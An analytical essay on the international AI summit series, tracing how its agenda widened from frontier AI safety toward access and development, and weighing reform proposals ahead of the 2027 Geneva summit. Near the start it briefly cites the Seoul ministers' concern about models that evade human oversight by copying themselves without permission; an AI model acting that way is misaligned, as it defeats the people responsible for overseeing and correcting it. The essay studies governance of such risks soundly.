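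The Seoul figures understate the summit's attention to risk, because the ministers' statement uses "risk" 22 times, more than the Bletchley text. It is also more specific, naming two sources of severe risk: models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight, for instance by copying themselves without permission. The ministers planned to work out thresholds above which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The Paris statement does not mention thresholds. The founding subject therefore got its most detailed treatment at the second summit, after the hosts had widened the agenda.

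Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley Park, all except Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the New Delhi text. Most of these governments probably still believed in the risks they had described 27 months earlier, but saw no harm in signing a text about access and skills.

Unlike a G7 communiqué, an AI summit declaration does not need consensus. A government that dislikes the text can decline to sign, as the United States and Britain did in Paris, and the host can still publish it. The host has to choose between a stronger text and more signatories. India's declaration has the most signatories so far, and in it governments "take note" of initiatives six times and use the word "voluntary" ten times.

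Officials settled the texts of the last two summits before the leaders arrived. EU governments approved the Paris statement in writing on 6 February 2025, four days before the summit, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). A draft of the New Delhi declaration circulated in Brussels on 10 February 2026, nine days before its adoption. The draft, reproduced in the Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), matches the final version apart from grammar corrections and a blank for the number of countries. Anyone who wanted the word "risk" in the text would have had to persuade officials before the summit.

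### A mandate with room for every host

The founders stated a purpose in the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed to identify AI safety risks of shared concern, build a common scientific understanding of them and write national policies in response. But they promised to cooperate through existing bodies and "other relevant initiatives", of which future AI safety summits were only one example. The declaration also has a paragraph on the digital divide between countries and lists food security and biodiversity among the good uses for AI, so India could have quoted it in support of nearly everything on the New Delhi agenda.

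The name of the series did not protect the founding agenda either. The nuclear security summits kept their name throughout, but the AI summits dropped the word "Safety" at the second meeting, and the words "Action" and "Impact" in later titles could describe a summit on anything. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) calls the coming meeting the fifth "dedicated to AI governance", a broader subject than the founders'.

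The texts also contain less and less about the series. The governments at Bletchley Park looked forward to meeting again in 2024, and the Seoul leaders looked forward to the summit in France. The Paris statement ends with a list of coming events that includes a summit in Kigali and a UN conference in Geneva, but not the summit that India was to host a year later. The New Delhi declaration mentions no future summit.

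### How the hosts take over from one another

No rule governs who hosts next. Switzerland declared its interest in June 2025, in the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025), and prepared its plans with India. The Swiss government expected the final decision at the New Delhi summit. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, met Prime Minister Narendra Modi there and secured the venue, so the current host seems to have had more say than the other participants. This process is quick and avoids the kind of deadlock that Türkiye and Australia reached over COP31, but it doesn't require anyone to ask candidates what they intend to do with the founding agenda.

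In Seoul, South Korea shared the chair with Britain, the previous host. Safety remained one of the three themes, and the ministers thanked both countries for their work on it. In Paris, France shared the chair with India, the next host, whose interest in access and development then shaped the following summit. Two cases are not much evidence, but they suggest that the partner's priorities carry forward under a joint chair, so if the founders wanted continuity on safety, they needed a partner who shared that aim.

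The hosts have otherwise set their own agendas. An article on the policy site Digital Watch, *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI*, describes the earlier summits as reflecting "the character of their hosts". Velasco and colleagues also note that the first hosts had expertise in the safety of advanced AI, and that later hosts might not have as much.

The gaps between summits have grown as well. The second summit came more than six months after the first, the third nearly nine months after that, and the fourth, in New Delhi, a year later. The Geneva summit will come 16 months after New Delhi. In a field that changes monthly, a subject left off one summit's agenda may wait more than a year for the next.

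### What became of the safety work

Companies made the clearest promises on the founding subject, at the Seoul summit. Sixteen developers from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish frameworks by the Paris summit explaining how they would measure severe risks and what level they would consider intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

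The deadline prompted some signatories to act. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in the week or so before the Paris summit, just as governments had hurried to finish house gifts for the nuclear summits. Other signatories published nothing in time. In the Paris text, governments only "note" the commitments, in half a sentence, and the New Delhi text does not mention them.

Regulators took up part of the summits' work. Velasco and colleagues say the company commitments gave the EU something to build on in its code of practice for general-purpose AI. In 2025 California passed a law requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Companies that ignore these rules risk a penalty, not just the embarrassment of breaking a summit commitment. But the rules apply in only two jurisdictions, while the summit commitments covered companies in several more.

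In New Delhi the companies signed a different set of promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The first concerns data on how people use AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). Such data could help governments spot problems, but the promise does not limit what a company may build.

The science report, now called the International AI Safety Report, has lasted best. Bengio's group issued an interim version before Seoul, the first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. The Paris and New Delhi texts don't mention the report, but it still came out because it has its own staff and timetable and doesn't need a communiqué. But summits don't have to discuss its findings.

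The network of safety institutes has fared worse. Leaders in Seoul expressed a "shared ambition" to create it, and nine countries and the EU's AI office joined. Its members hoped to compare testing methods and share information about models. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and the network dropped "safety" from its name that December. Testing continued under the new names, so the change reflects politics more than a shift in the work.

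The network looks like a weaker version of the Financial Stability Board, without its charter, secretariat or compulsory reviews. The Seoul leaders listed steps that the institutes "may" take and required none of them. China, which has some of the world's strongest AI companies, is not a member. In the New Delhi declaration, governments take note of an "International Network of AI for Science Institutions", which has a similar name but is meant to help researchers use AI.

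### Has the series drifted?

Judging by their texts, the AI summits have drifted from their founding agenda. Skills, energy use and access for poorer countries all appeared in the Seoul ministers' statement and again in Paris and New Delhi, under three different hosts. Attention to frontier risk fell both in the declarations and in the companies' pledges, which are separate evidence.

Some of the safety work moved to regulators, the institutes and Bengio's group, much as the G7's leaders handed economic policy to their finance ministers. But the Seoul ministers also gave themselves the task of setting risk thresholds by a certain date, and no later summit text assigns that task to anyone. Companies have instead decided for themselves how much danger from their own models is too much.

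The wider agenda would count as adaptation if the problem the summits were founded to address had faded or changed, but it has grown. The governments at Bletchley were concerned about models whose abilities would keep increasing, and today's models are far more capable than those of 2023. The summits have nonetheless given the problem less attention.

Widening the agenda does not seem to have displaced the discussion of risks by itself, though. The Seoul ministers covered innovation, energy, skills and development without shortening their discussion of severe risks. The sharper change came in Paris, with a new host and three weeks after a new American president took office. Krishnamurthy (2025) reported in *AI Action Summit* that the discussion of risks had been sidelined there. A host that wanted to keep discussing risks could have done so on a broad agenda.

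### The case for the wider summits

Supporters of the newer subjects can point out that the leaders' text in Seoul was signed only by the EU and ten countries, all of them rich. No leader from Africa, Latin America or South Asia signed it. Only a few countries build frontier models, and governments that have them or expect to naturally worry most about losing control of them. For most of the others, the urgent question is whether their people will be able to use AI at all. The New Delhi declaration calls reliable digital infrastructure and affordable connections "prerequisites", and a government whose schools lack electricity may reasonably put these needs ahead of preventing a hypothetical catastrophe.

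These subjects came up before the French and Indian summits, in the Bletchley Declaration, which promised to help developing countries build up their abilities in AI and close the development gap. On this view, later hosts were keeping a promise that the founders had made and then neglected. The climate treaty's promises of money and technology are a parallel.

Legitimacy also matters. Countries without frontier developers would suffer from an accident or an attack as much as anyone, and some of them will have to enforce whatever rules the others write. They have little reason to adopt rules from a group that would not discuss their concerns. The exclusiveness of the nuclear security summits caused lasting resentment at the IAEA. Velasco, who favours a narrower series, agrees that a broad agenda allows more discussion of neglected subjects and lets people consider the connections between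 them.

A wide agenda may also have kept the large powers involved. China signed in Paris but not in Seoul, and the United States signed in Seoul but not in Paris. Only the Bletchley and New Delhi texts have both countries' signatures. If American officials no longer wanted to talk about safety, a host who insisted on it might have driven them away and perhaps ended the series.

These are good reasons to discuss access, and they show that the founding agenda was narrower than many governments would have chosen. They are less convincing as a defence of the New Delhi text, which did little for access either. The signatories promised no money or computing power in it. Nolan reports a "$200 billion boost" from the summit, but companies decide where such investments go, and they invest first in large markets. A small country that endorsed the declaration got a voluntary charter, a few guides and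 a collection of useful examples. Keeping both great powers on the list had a similar drawback, since the text they signed avoided the problem that only they and a few others could do much about.

### The Oxford proposal

On 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues published a plan for structuring the series. The memo came from the University of Oxford, but its contributors included Bengio and people from Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University in Beijing and several research groups. They recommended keeping advanced AI as the core subject because no other forum was dedicated to it.

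They considered limiting the summits to the safety of advanced AI, as at Bletchley Park, and thought this might look too negative. They also considered the French approach, which took in every kind of AI. In their view it risked replacing the small group of frontier developers with a much larger set of technology companies, and drawing the summits into quarrels over matters such as social media. They settled on two tracks:

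- **Track 1** would deal with the governance of advanced AI. Its members would be countries with strong AI industries, experts or regulations, and the leading companies would join as members or observers. Track 1 members would set its agenda together.
- **Track 2** would deal with AI in the public interest. The host would choose its subjects and invite a wider range of countries.

The rest of the plan was meant to hold the two together from year to year. A small core team would stay in place when the host changed, and a troika of hosts would plan together. Track 1 members would keep a multi-year roadmap, updated with expert advice. They would also choose each host two years ahead, from bids within the region whose turn it was. Summits would stay annual, with smaller meetings in between.

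The idea of two tracks has the best support from other summit series. The G20's finance track has widened much less than its sherpa track. An ambitious host could use Track 2 for causes outside the main text, as governments used gift baskets at the nuclear summits.

But the finance track was well established before leaders took over the G20, and its members run ministries and central banks. Track 1 would have to build that standing from nothing, and its members would need to reach agreement, with both the United States and China on the provisional list of 16. Governments increasingly treat frontier models as strategic assets, so the models might be as hard to discuss as military stocks were at the nuclear summits.

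A small permanent staff would be cheap and probably useful. Even a few people could have reminded the French hosts in late 2024 that the Seoul ministers expected proposals on thresholds. But like the climate secretariat, they could not have made the hosts take up the subject.

The troika is the weakest part of the plan. The G20's troika has coordinated without binding anyone. The AI troika for New Delhi would have been France, India and Switzerland, none of which made frontier risk its main subject. They might have planned together smoothly and still produced much the same summit, because a troika preserves continuity with recent summits, and the agenda was already wide after Paris.

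The roadmap has a similar gap. Under the Oxford plan, hosts would keep "final authority" over the results of their summits, so a host could approve the roadmap and then publish something unrelated to it. The climate conferences' rule on unfinished items would be harder to evade, though in time it would fill the agenda with stalled items.

As drafted, the memo's method of choosing hosts would have excluded Switzerland, which volunteered for 2027, even though the memo also recommends neutral venues. Only Track 1 members could bid, and Switzerland is not on the provisional list.

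Velasco makes a separate argument that depends less on rules. Senior officials and company heads already receive invitations to the G7, the G20, the World Economic Forum and several other meetings that discuss AI. They can't attend them all, so they will choose those that offer something different. A series that covers everything will overlap with the rest and lose its most important guests. It will also accumulate promises on too many subjects for anyone to track. Velasco proposes centring the summits on advanced AI and tying their agenda to the work of the safety institutes, with working groups that continue from one host to the next. The G20's experience supports the warning about accumulating promises. The warning about attendance is harder to judge, since the broadest summit so far, in New Delhi, drew many heads of state and technology executives.

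### Geneva and the United Nations

The Swiss Federal Council announced its plans on 12 August 2026 in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity for everyone and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, will lead the preparations. The main event should cost around 6 million Swiss francs. The government has promised that sponsors will not influence the agenda or the political results.

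The Swiss programme brings back the word "safe", which makes it closer to the founding agenda than the New Delhi declaration was. However, safe use is different from the safety of the models themselves. A hospital can use a system responsibly while its developer loses control of a more powerful one, which is the risk that concerned the founders.

Other signs point to a broad summit. In July 2026 the Swiss minister responsible, Albert Rösti, promised to emphasize participation by developing countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats. The official programme of events leading up to Geneva also includes a conference on how middle-sized countries can depend less on American and Chinese AI, the subject of C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026). That would be another new subject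 for the series if the summit itself takes it up.

Rösti was speaking at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the United Nations held in Geneva that month. More than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants took part, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), an account by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The UN has also created an independent scientific panel on AI. The signatories of the Paris statement had backed both the dialogue and the panel.

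The dialogue weakens one of the main arguments for a wide summit. Governments that want to discuss access, skills or development now have a forum where every country has a seat, and nearly twice as many countries attended it as endorsed the New Delhi text. A summit that covers the same subjects with fewer countries offers them little. The series' original subject, the safety of the most advanced models, gains least from a meeting of 170 governments, because a few countries and companies control those models and would have to change what they do. Velasco and colleagues saw the summits as an "agile complement" to the UN in this sense.

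That division of labour calls for caution. A small group on advanced AI would probably cause resentment at the UN, especially if it issued rules for others. Some governments may also prefer to discuss the founding subject at the UN, where they have a say that a small group would not give them. But the United States told the UN in 2025 that it rejected central control of AI by international bodies, so meetings outside the UN may be the only ones where American and Chinese officials discuss frontier risks with other governments.

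Switzerland could try a version of this without waiting for the series to be reformed, because a host sets its own programme and guest list. It could hold a closed session on the most capable models for the countries and companies that build them, take up the threshold question that the Seoul ministers left open, and publish the result as a pledge by those who agree. The August plan contains no such session, though it does call for partnerships and joint approaches that last beyond the summit.
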